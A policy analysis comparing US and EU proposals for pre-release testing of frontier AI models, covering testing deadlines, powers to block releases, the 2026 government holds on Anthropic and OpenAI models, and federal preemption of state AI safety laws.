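CAISI could instead cut each test to about three and a half weeks and get through all 30, but only if the models arrived at even intervals. Releases tend to cluster, partly because companies respond to one another. Suppose three models arrive on the same Monday, each with a 30-day deadline. The two teams start on the first two and finish on day 28. That leaves two days to test the third model before its developer may release it, or six days if it arrives that Friday instead.

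Now change only the default:

| If CAISI hasn't finished by day 30 | Testing of the third model | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | Two days | The public, which gets a model that CAISI has barely examined |
| CAISI gets one extension of 30 days | Four weeks, ending on day 56 | The developer and its customers, who wait up to 26 days beyond the original deadline |
| The developer must wait until CAISI finishes | Four weeks, ending on day 56 | The developer and its customers, for as long as the queue lasts |

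The extension and the indefinite wait have the same result for these three models, but not over a year. CAISI receives 30 models a year and can finish testing 26, so the queue keeps growing. Even if releases were evenly spaced, the wait would exceed the extra 30 days after about seven months, and some models would again be released without a full test. If developers had to wait until CAISI finished, every model would eventually get its full four-week test, but a model submitted at the end of the first year would wait about eight weeks for its test to begin, and one submitted a year later would wait about 16.

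Each default can also be misused. If a developer may release a model when its test runs late, Larkfield can submit its model on the day two competitors submit theirs and expect a short test. If the developer must wait for the test to finish, an administration that dislikes Larkfield can delay its model by leaving the test unfinished. Testing models in the order they arrive and publishing the queue would make both tactics harder. Developers would also need a quick way to ask a court to order CAISI to finish a late test.

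A third team would help more than any of these rules. CAISI could then do 39 tests a year, and all three models from the busy Monday would get four weeks of testing and finish before the deadline. OpenAI's default would rarely matter if CAISI had enough staff, so it is most generous to developers when Congress has given CAISI too little money. Khan likewise writes that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". She suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

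An extension is a reasonable compromise for an occasional rush, but the bill still has to specify what happens when the extension runs out. It could let the developer release the model only to trusted partners, including defenders, until the test is finished.

Under the June blueprint, the developer can release a model once the testing deadline passes, and CAISI couldn't block the release even if it finished testing on time. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* described the company's September proposal as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which readers may take to mean that a model can't be released until it has been through one.

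Hassabis doesn't say what happens if a review runs late. In the voluntary stage of his proposal, the developer could presumably still release on its planned date. In the compulsory stage, an unfinished test would apparently keep the model out of the US market. A bill based on his essay would need to set a deadline for the standards body, or it would create the open-ended review that developers fear.

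Anthropic's Framework puts the risk of a rushed review on the developer. It sets no deadline for the evaluator, but an agency could decide afterwards that the evaluator had too little time. The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem. Larkfield would therefore have a reason to give its evaluator more than five days, but it wouldn't know how many were enough because the Framework doesn't set a minimum.

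### Chemicals before and after 2016

US chemicals law has used both extreme defaults for late reviews. Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review for good cause, up to 180 days in total. If it took no action before the review period ended, the company could start production, even though nobody had found the chemical safe.

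Congress reversed this in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA must now make a formal finding about a chemical's risk before production can begin. If it misses the deadline, it must generally refund the company's fee, but it still has to make a decision, and the company has to wait for it. Many reviews have since taken much longer than 90 days, and manufacturers have complained about the backlog. The burden of a slow review has shifted from the people exposed to the chemicals to the companies that want to sell them.

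OpenAI's proposal resembles the pre-2016 rule but is weaker in one respect, because that rule let the EPA restrict a chemical if it acted before the review period ended. The post-2016 rule is closer to Hassabis's compulsory stage. It also gives the agency a small financial incentive to finish on time. Neither OpenAI nor Hassabis proposes such an incentive for the body that would test AI models.

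## Whether a bad result can stop a release

If CAISI finished on time and reported that Larkfield's model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a virus, a separate clause would determine whether anyone could keep the model off the market. Some proposals would not let the tester block a release, while others would require the model to pass the test before it could be sold.

### From advice to a required pass

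OpenAI states in its blueprint that CAISI should "recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". Larkfield would have to publish the finding and its response, but it could disagree with the finding and release the model anyway.

Larkfield might still be penalized. The blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies fail to meet their safety obligations, which include putting appropriate safeguards in place. A regulator could try to fine Larkfield for releasing a model whose filters CAISI had found inadequate. Larkfield would answer that ignoring a recommendation isn't a violation, and the blueprint doesn't settle the point. The proposed ban on federal agencies using unevaluated models wouldn't affect Larkfield, because its model would have been evaluated, even if it did badly.

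OpenAI also writes that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI innovation, yet it would let each laboratory make its own release decisions. It says CAISI's findings would inform elected officials, who could then tighten the rules. That might work for the next generation of models, but it would not affect the one CAISI had just tested.

In his September call for mandatory national rules, Lehane said governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He doesn't say who would enforce the bars, and where he commits to stopping, he describes OpenAI halting its own work under its own safety framework. The call is therefore consistent with OpenAI's position in June, when it wanted testing to be compulsory and the tester's conclusions to be advisory, although it sounds like a change. A legislator could ask OpenAI whether it would obey an order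 to stop once a model had crossed one of these bars.

Google's white paper does not expressly give anyone the power to block a model. Its phrase "ultimate veto" describes how government agencies supervise bodies such as FINRA. FARO would "enforce" safety measures, but Google names no penalty for a developer that fails an audit or falsely attests that it has followed its own framework. FINRA, by comparison, can expel a firm from the brokerage business.

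Google would also let a company address an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. Fixing problems early is good, but a report finished afterward may not show how serious they were. Even for the later phase, when auditors might examine the models themselves, Google doesn't say that a model would have to pass.

Under Hassabis's proposal, once the assessment protocol had proved effective, frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would be "required to pass it to be deployed in the US market". He leaves the standards body to define "pass", which is difficult for a test of hacking ability because a high score signals danger but also describes what a company wants to buy to defend its own network. For a closed model, the pass mark could depend on how well the safeguards keep that ability from attackers. For an open model,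 whose users can remove the safeguards, it would probably have to depend on the ability itself.

The tests might also change every quarter, so a model could pass in March and fail the June version. Hassabis doesn't say whether a released model would have to take the new test, or how a developer could appeal. He suggests the scheme could be extended to coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories, which would affect models still in development as well as those awaiting release.

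### Anthropic's four violations

Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers a set of options. A government agency would review developers' risk reports, system cards and the outside evaluations for any of four violations.

A developer that hasn't completed or published a required report or evaluation is in violation, regardless of how dangerous its model is. This is the easiest violation to prove, and it gives the agency a way to respond to a company that refuses to be examined.

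The agency can reject a review if the evaluator wasn't sufficiently qualified or disinterested. If the legislature hasn't set up licences or standards, though, the agency has to make a judgement that the developer can dispute.

The agency can act without showing that the model is dangerous if it shows that testers had too little time or access for anyone to find out. Larkfield's five days of testing with the filters on would be a good case for using this power.

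**A finding of significant risk.** The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation concludes that the developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards. Of the four, only this one depends on a bad result. It gives a developer a reason to avoid the word "significant" in its own report. Anthropic's proposed ban on misleading statements would discourage that, but would be hard to apply to a matter of judgement.

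The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing "further covered models" until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ban covers only later models, so if Larkfield releases a model and the evaluator then reports a significant risk, the ban stops Larkfield's next model. Only the limits for extreme cases would affect the model already in use. A drafter who wants to stop the dangerous model should require evaluation before release and extend the ban to the model evaluated.

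Anthropic also lists safeguards against overreach, and these could remove much of what the violations give:

- With *court enforcement*, the agency can't impose a remedy itself and has to sue for it. This protects developers from a hostile administration. But developers replace models every few months, so an ordinary lawsuit could outlast the model. Anthropic suggests fast-tracking urgent cases, or letting the agency act provisionally and reversing its order after a set period if no court upholds it.
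- *Cabined discretion* means the agency can act only on the four violations and never on its own assessment of risk. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that Larkfield's model solves the very step at which a real group of attackers has failed. No one could use that to stop the model until Larkfield or its evaluator reported a significant risk, and the evaluator may lack the clearance to hear about it.
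- *Consistent treatment* requires the same standard for models of equivalent capability, with quick judicial review. It costs the public little, since it takes away only the power to treat similar models differently.

Anthropic says governments can mix these elements. A statute could therefore draw on the Framework whether it let an agency ban releases by its own order or only sue for fines over missing documents. Anthropic supports a power to block releases, but a legislator can't tell from that which of these statutes the company would back.

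### How Anthropic's view moved

Anthropic took a more restrictive view in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, and would have let the state attorney general sue before any harm had occurred. In a letter to legislators that July, Anthropic asked them to narrow this "pre-harm enforcement" drastically. Under its proposal, each company would decide what went into its protocol, and the state could act before harm occurred only if the company had failed to write, publish or follow the protocol, had made materially false statements about it, or had created an imminent catastrophic risk.

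Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for officials to know which precautions to prescribe. It wanted companies to find their own, motivated by the threat of liability after a catastrophe. Legislators adopted some of the changes it proposed. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

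The 2026 Framework would go further by letting an agency act because an evaluation was superficial, or because it found a significant risk that wasn't imminent. The developer would no longer be the only one to decide whether its precautions were good enough.

In October 2026 Anthropic partly returned to its earlier position. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, describes a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

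Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department could not shut down a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt the model's development, release or internal use.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the Framework's proposals. It matches them on most points, but its power to block a release, as reported, is close to the exception for imminent risks in the 2024 letter. The word "imminent" could be a serious obstacle in Larkfield's case. The model can help someone grow a virus, but a judge might call the risk grave and still not imminent if nobody knows of a person who is trying to grow one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft, so the wording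 may change.

### Bills that would let officials act

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The bill would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

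The order would follow a warning from a licensed private assessor, who would also have 72 hours to report the risk. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the bill doesn't require the assessor, the Secretary or anyone else to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Larkfield could launch its model between two assessments, before anyone had checked whether there was reason to use the emergency power.

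The bill may also change, as Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system it considered capable of catastrophic harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports a fine of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That would soon ruin the smallest company covered, whose $500 million in annual AI revenue comes to about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could keep paying for much longer.

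In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying a powerful model unless they took part in testing by the Department of Energy, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The model would not have to pass, so a company that handed over everything the department asked for would comply even if the result was terrible.

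| Proposal | What a bad result can lead to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Recommendations; publication of the findings and the company's response | The developer |
| Google's white paper | Corrections before the audit report is final | The developer; no power to block is stated |
| Anthropic's Framework | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on released models | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
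| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | A halt, if the risk is imminent and large enough | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An emergency suspension or restriction, even during development | The Commerce Secretary |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | No release in the US market | Apparently the standards body |

### The case for a veto and the case against

Sexton argues that a model that fails its review should not reach the public. The United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before people are exposed to them, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. Disclosure warns people about a danger without removing it, and people can't protect themselves from a virus by declining to use the model that helped someone grow it. A later lawsuit couldn't undo the deaths, and the threat of one deters less as the possible disaster gets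 bigger, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

His own memo contains two of the best arguments on the other side. Developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A veto in the executive branch also gives every future president a way to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Officials have an incentive to be too cautious as well, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notice a useful product they held back.

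A veto will also sometimes be wrong, probably more often than its supporters expect. Suppose one frontier release in 100 is truly dangerous, and a test catches every dangerous model but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the test would stop the dangerous one and about five that were safe, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. (Nobody knows the real rates.)

Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how long a mistaken block lasts. Five three-week delays would do little harm compared with an epidemic, but five two-year delays would do real damage, including to people waiting for better defensive tools. Sexton wants any block to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. This answers much of the objection about mistakes but less of the one about politics, since even a short, well-timed block can hurt a disfavoured company.

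### What Washington held up in 2026

The US government delayed or withdrew two companies' models in 2026 without a statute designed for the purpose, so there is some evidence of how such a power works.

In April, Anthropic was giving selected organisations access to its Mythos model, which could carry out cyberattacks, and wanted to add about 70 more for a total of roughly 120. The administration told the company it opposed the expansion, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The report describes a disagreement, not a legal order.

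Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Americans could still legally use them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was already on sale, so the shutdown was a recall.

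The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers had been without the models for 19 days, except for a small group of American cybersecurity firms that the authorities had allowed to use Mythos 5 again a week earlier. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

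The directive's legal authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China.

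Lawyers disagreed about whether export law can be used this way to restrict access to a model. Lawfare found the framework at least plausible on its face. A critical essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog pointed out that the letter covered the models themselves, though customers receive only the models' answers, and that the department had previously said potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Anthropic complied first and objected afterwards, as a company has few other options when such a letter takes effect immediately.

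It's also hard to tell whether the government was right. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that this method exposed minor software flaws that other public models could find too. The company has an interest in playing down the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global, and said that CAISI's part of the department did such assessments. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order.

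Sexton contrasts Anthropic's treatment with that of OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 stayed on the market although he considers it similarly capable. He bases this on a software company's comparison of coding skills, which is weak evidence. The government could have settled the matter by publishing an assessment of both models, but it didn't.

Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a release and says it came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science policy office. OpenAI first gave access to about 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI.

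That is a delay of 13 days, but at least some of it may have happened anyway. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had itself planned two more weeks of attacks on the model's safeguards by human testers before the wider launch.

No law required OpenAI to wait. When the press reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed out that Trump's June order bars mandatory licensing. But Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI still had good reason to agree to the request, because it had just seen Lutnick's department take a competitor's best models off the market.

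| What was held up | How long | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos, April | Not clear | None cited in the reports; the White House objected |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already released | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July | Export control directive from the Commerce Department |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |

These cases weaken the argument that government intervention must be slow, since both summer holds ended within three weeks. They give much more support to the fear of arbitrary decisions, because nobody published the criteria and a company that thought it was being treated unfairly had no dedicated appeal process. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime, with no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power.

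The cases also show that the administration can stop a model even without a law giving an agency the power to block releases. Declining to pass such a law therefore won't leave the decision with developers, which weakens one argument against it. Anthropic itself said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

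A statute would improve on the informal method only if it also kept officials from using informal routes instead. Anthropic's draft tries to do this by barring other agencies from suspending a model and requiring the Commerce Department to go to a judge. But the June directive was formally a licence requirement for foreign users, and the department might argue that this isn't a suspension. If the statutory process is meant to be the only one, the statute should mention export controls by name. Any limit on those controls needs care, because officials may have a real reason to keep a model from a hostile state even when it is safe to sell at home.

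### The European Commission's powers

EU law includes a power to take a model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Both American holds had ended by then.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the provider's ordinary interface or for deeper technical access, including to source code.

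The Commission can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reductions only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may first open a structured dialogue and can make binding any commitments the provider offers.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or denies access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion. The provider can see the Commission's preliminary findings and respond before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its letter in June.

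However, the Act doesn't make a provider wait for the Commission's approval before release. If Larkfield launched its model in Europe, the Commission would have to gather its evidence while people were using the model. A recall could still limit the damage if Larkfield ran the model on its own servers, but it would come too late if Larkfield had published the weights.

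## Whether federal or European rules replace other testing duties

Larkfield sells its model in Europe, California, New York and Illinois, so it may owe duties to four governments. Developers would like compliance with one set of rules to satisfy the others, and lawmakers can arrange that in two ways.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter, so a state can't enforce a duty that Congress has preempted, even if the federal government requires nothing in its place. An equivalence clause leaves the state duty in force but lets a company satisfy it by complying with other rules, such as a federal rule or a European code. A state can write an equivalence clause itself and later repeal it, but only Congress can undo a preemption clause. Either clause can excuse Larkfield from a test that no one else then carries out.

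### OpenAI's 2025 letter

OpenAI first asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework," such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025) made the request to Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, while the legislature was considering SB 53. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI, so it would have qualified on both grounds.

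Lehane argued that national bodies, unlike states, can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason to prefer a CAISI test to a Californian one, but the letter's proposal didn't require one. Under that proposal, Larkfield could have signed an agreement with CAISI, sent it no models, and still counted as compliant with California's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. CAISI could not have objected, because its agreements are voluntary.

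*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog essay by nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks the least demanding regime. That criticism is fair for the federal half of the proposal but less so for the European half, since the EU code calls for outside evaluation of models and SB 53 doesn't.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September with a much narrower equivalence clause. It lets the state's emergency services office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's rules on reporting critical safety incidents, provided the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare this to the office, and it violates California law if it then fails to meet the federal standard.

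A drafter could use the same design for testing. The state would name the federal test it accepts, and a developer would get credit for completing the test rather than for signing up for it. New York and Illinois have their own statutes, so a federal rule that California accepted wouldn't automatically count in those states.

### Reverse federalism

By June 2026, OpenAI wanted states to work out a common approach to frontier safety and Congress to then adopt it nationwide, a process its blueprint calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the foundation. It says Congress should preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework is "in place".

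"In place" could mean that Congress has passed the law or that the law is working. If it means passed, states would lose their powers on a known date, but federal testing would not start until CAISI was ready, and no date is set for that.

OpenAI also uses the *risk* a law addresses to define what states would give up. If Congress required yearly audits of how companies manage biological risk, a state law requiring someone to test models for that risk would no longer apply, even though no federal tester had replaced the state's.

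In July Lehane added that, until Congress acts, states can build a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. His three core elements are a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits, none of which requires an outsider to test a model. A state that followed his list would leave model testing to the federal government.

His account also weakens the case for hurrying, because if the state laws already match, complying with a third costs a company little more than complying with two.

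### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic says Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's Framework for addressing catastrophic risk. Even then, Anthropic says, preemption should cover only the functions Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. It wants courts to resolve any ambiguity outside those functions in favour of the states.

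If a law defined preemption by function, the state biological testing requirement in the example above would remain in force, because Congress had taken over auditing but not testing. A drafter can use this part of Anthropic's position almost unchanged.

The other part is harder to apply because the Framework offers some measures, including the power to ban releases, only as options. If these options count among the "strongest measures", Congress couldn't preempt state laws without creating a way to block a dangerous model. If they don't, a law with reports, an evaluator and fines might be enough. Anthropic could reasonably argue for either reading, so a legislator should ask which it means before citing its support.

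Anthropic's condition also concerns what Congress enacts. Its plan gives developers six months after enactment to engage an evaluator. If state duties lapsed when the president signed the bill, a law that copied the Framework exactly would leave those six months with no outside evaluation required.

Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Meta and Microsoft have published no comparable terms for a testing law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, campaigns for a single national standard, but its campaign doesn't commit any member to a particular clause.

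### The case for one standard

CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It covers AI laws of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the cost of three frontier safety laws.

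The same problem affects counts of state bills. OpenAI (2025) warned that 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced that year, and states enacted 131 of them. Most of the bills did not concern testing frontier models.

Supporters of preemption also say it would protect small firms from compliance costs. Illinois's current audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small firms are already exempt. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that costly safety rules can protect established companies from newer rivals. If so, a demanding federal rule would have the same effect as a demanding state rule.

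Conflicting duties are a better argument for federal preemption. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier testing could create a similar conflict if a state required Larkfield to publish an evaluator's full findings on a virus while federal officials classified part of them.

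Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied on the same panel that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law prevails when a company can't obey both federal and state law, even if the federal statute has no preemption clause. But the company may have to go to court to prove that the laws conflict.

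The best reason to have a single tester is that testing requires access to secrets. Fifty states can't all have staff with security clearances, and each extra tester would add to the risk of theft. This supports having one federal test of dangerous capabilities, but it does little to justify stopping states from requiring a published safety framework or an audit, since neither gives the state a copy of the model.

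### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Congress has already rejected a broad version of preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law.

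Political pressure can work without that power. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

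People disagreed about which state laws the draft bill would override. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override existing state frontier laws, although a ban on state laws about model development would seem to include them. The same article quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

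The draft never became a bill, but its frontier safety provisions developed into the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, which won over some critics of the draft. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI auditing group AVERI, had worried about the June text but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to displacing state safeguards. The new clause covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date, whereas the old one would have expired after three years.

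On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. She hasn't released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, so her version has better prospects than it would have had in the summer. But any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

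### What the July text would displace

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the people who use AI systems, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy.

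A state might argue that the word "new" exempts obligations it imposed before Congress acted, which would save SB 53. But states may not "adopt *or enforce*" such laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws the sponsors were targeting. A court would have to decide whether that summary outweighs the wording. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by listing the statutes it means to displace.

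The summary also says that preemption matches the functions the bill takes over, which sounds like Anthropic's rule, but the match is poor in three respects.

Under the federal bill, Larkfield may not have to hire an auditor under either federal or state law. Suppose its annual revenue is $600 million and it has spent $900 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require it to hire an auditor. The federal bill would not, because its audit duty starts at $1 billion of such spending over three years. But the ban on state duties in Section 9 covers every company that builds an AI model, whatever its size, so Illinois could no longer require the audit.

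The ban also applies to models that the bill's federal duties don't cover. Those duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department may raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may take less computing over time. If a model below the threshold could guide a beginner through growing a virus, it would have no federal duties under the bill, and a state that ordered an outside assessment of it would be breaking federal law.

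Section 9 of the bill stops states from requiring developers to give outsiders access to a model for an evaluation of catastrophic risk. The bill's own assessments are ongoing rather than tied to a release, and they are required only of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A state therefore couldn't fill the gap by ordering a pre-release test for other developers.

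In exchange, the bill provides for a compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois, but with an express right of access to records, staff, systems and unredacted documents for the auditor. A breach of the bill's transparency rules can cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general who opt in can enforce those rules. For the largest companies, these provisions may well be stronger than current state rules.

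Floor preemption would fix much of this, but someone has to decide which law is "more protective". Suppose the federal test lasts four weeks and happens after release, while a state test lasts one week and happens before release. The federal test will probably find more, but the state test lets people act before customers have the model. A bill could avoid ranking the two by comparing individual duties rather than whole statutes and keeping any state duty that has no federal counterpart.

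| Text | What would replace the other duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter, 2025 | A signature on the EU code or on a federal safety agreement | On signing |
| California's SB 53 | A designated federal standard at least as strict, for incident reports only | When the developer opts in, and while it meets the standard |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal framework covering the same risks | When it is "in place" |
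| Anthropic's Framework | A federal regime at least as strong, function by function | After enactment, with no test of whether it works |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal law on disclosure, outside review and incident reports | No delay stated |
| Trahan's November outline | Federal law, except where the state's is more protective | Full text not released |

### What a US law would lose by accepting the EU code

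The EU code that OpenAI wanted California to accept dates from July 2025. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

For models that pose systemic risk, the code asks signatories to have independent outside evaluators test the model as well as their own staff doing so. The evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models and keep information secure, and the developer must give them adequate access and time. After release, a signatory should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's reasoning. This is more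 specific than anything in OpenAI's blueprint.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks it has already assessed and accepted, or that was on the market before the code. It can also skip the evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

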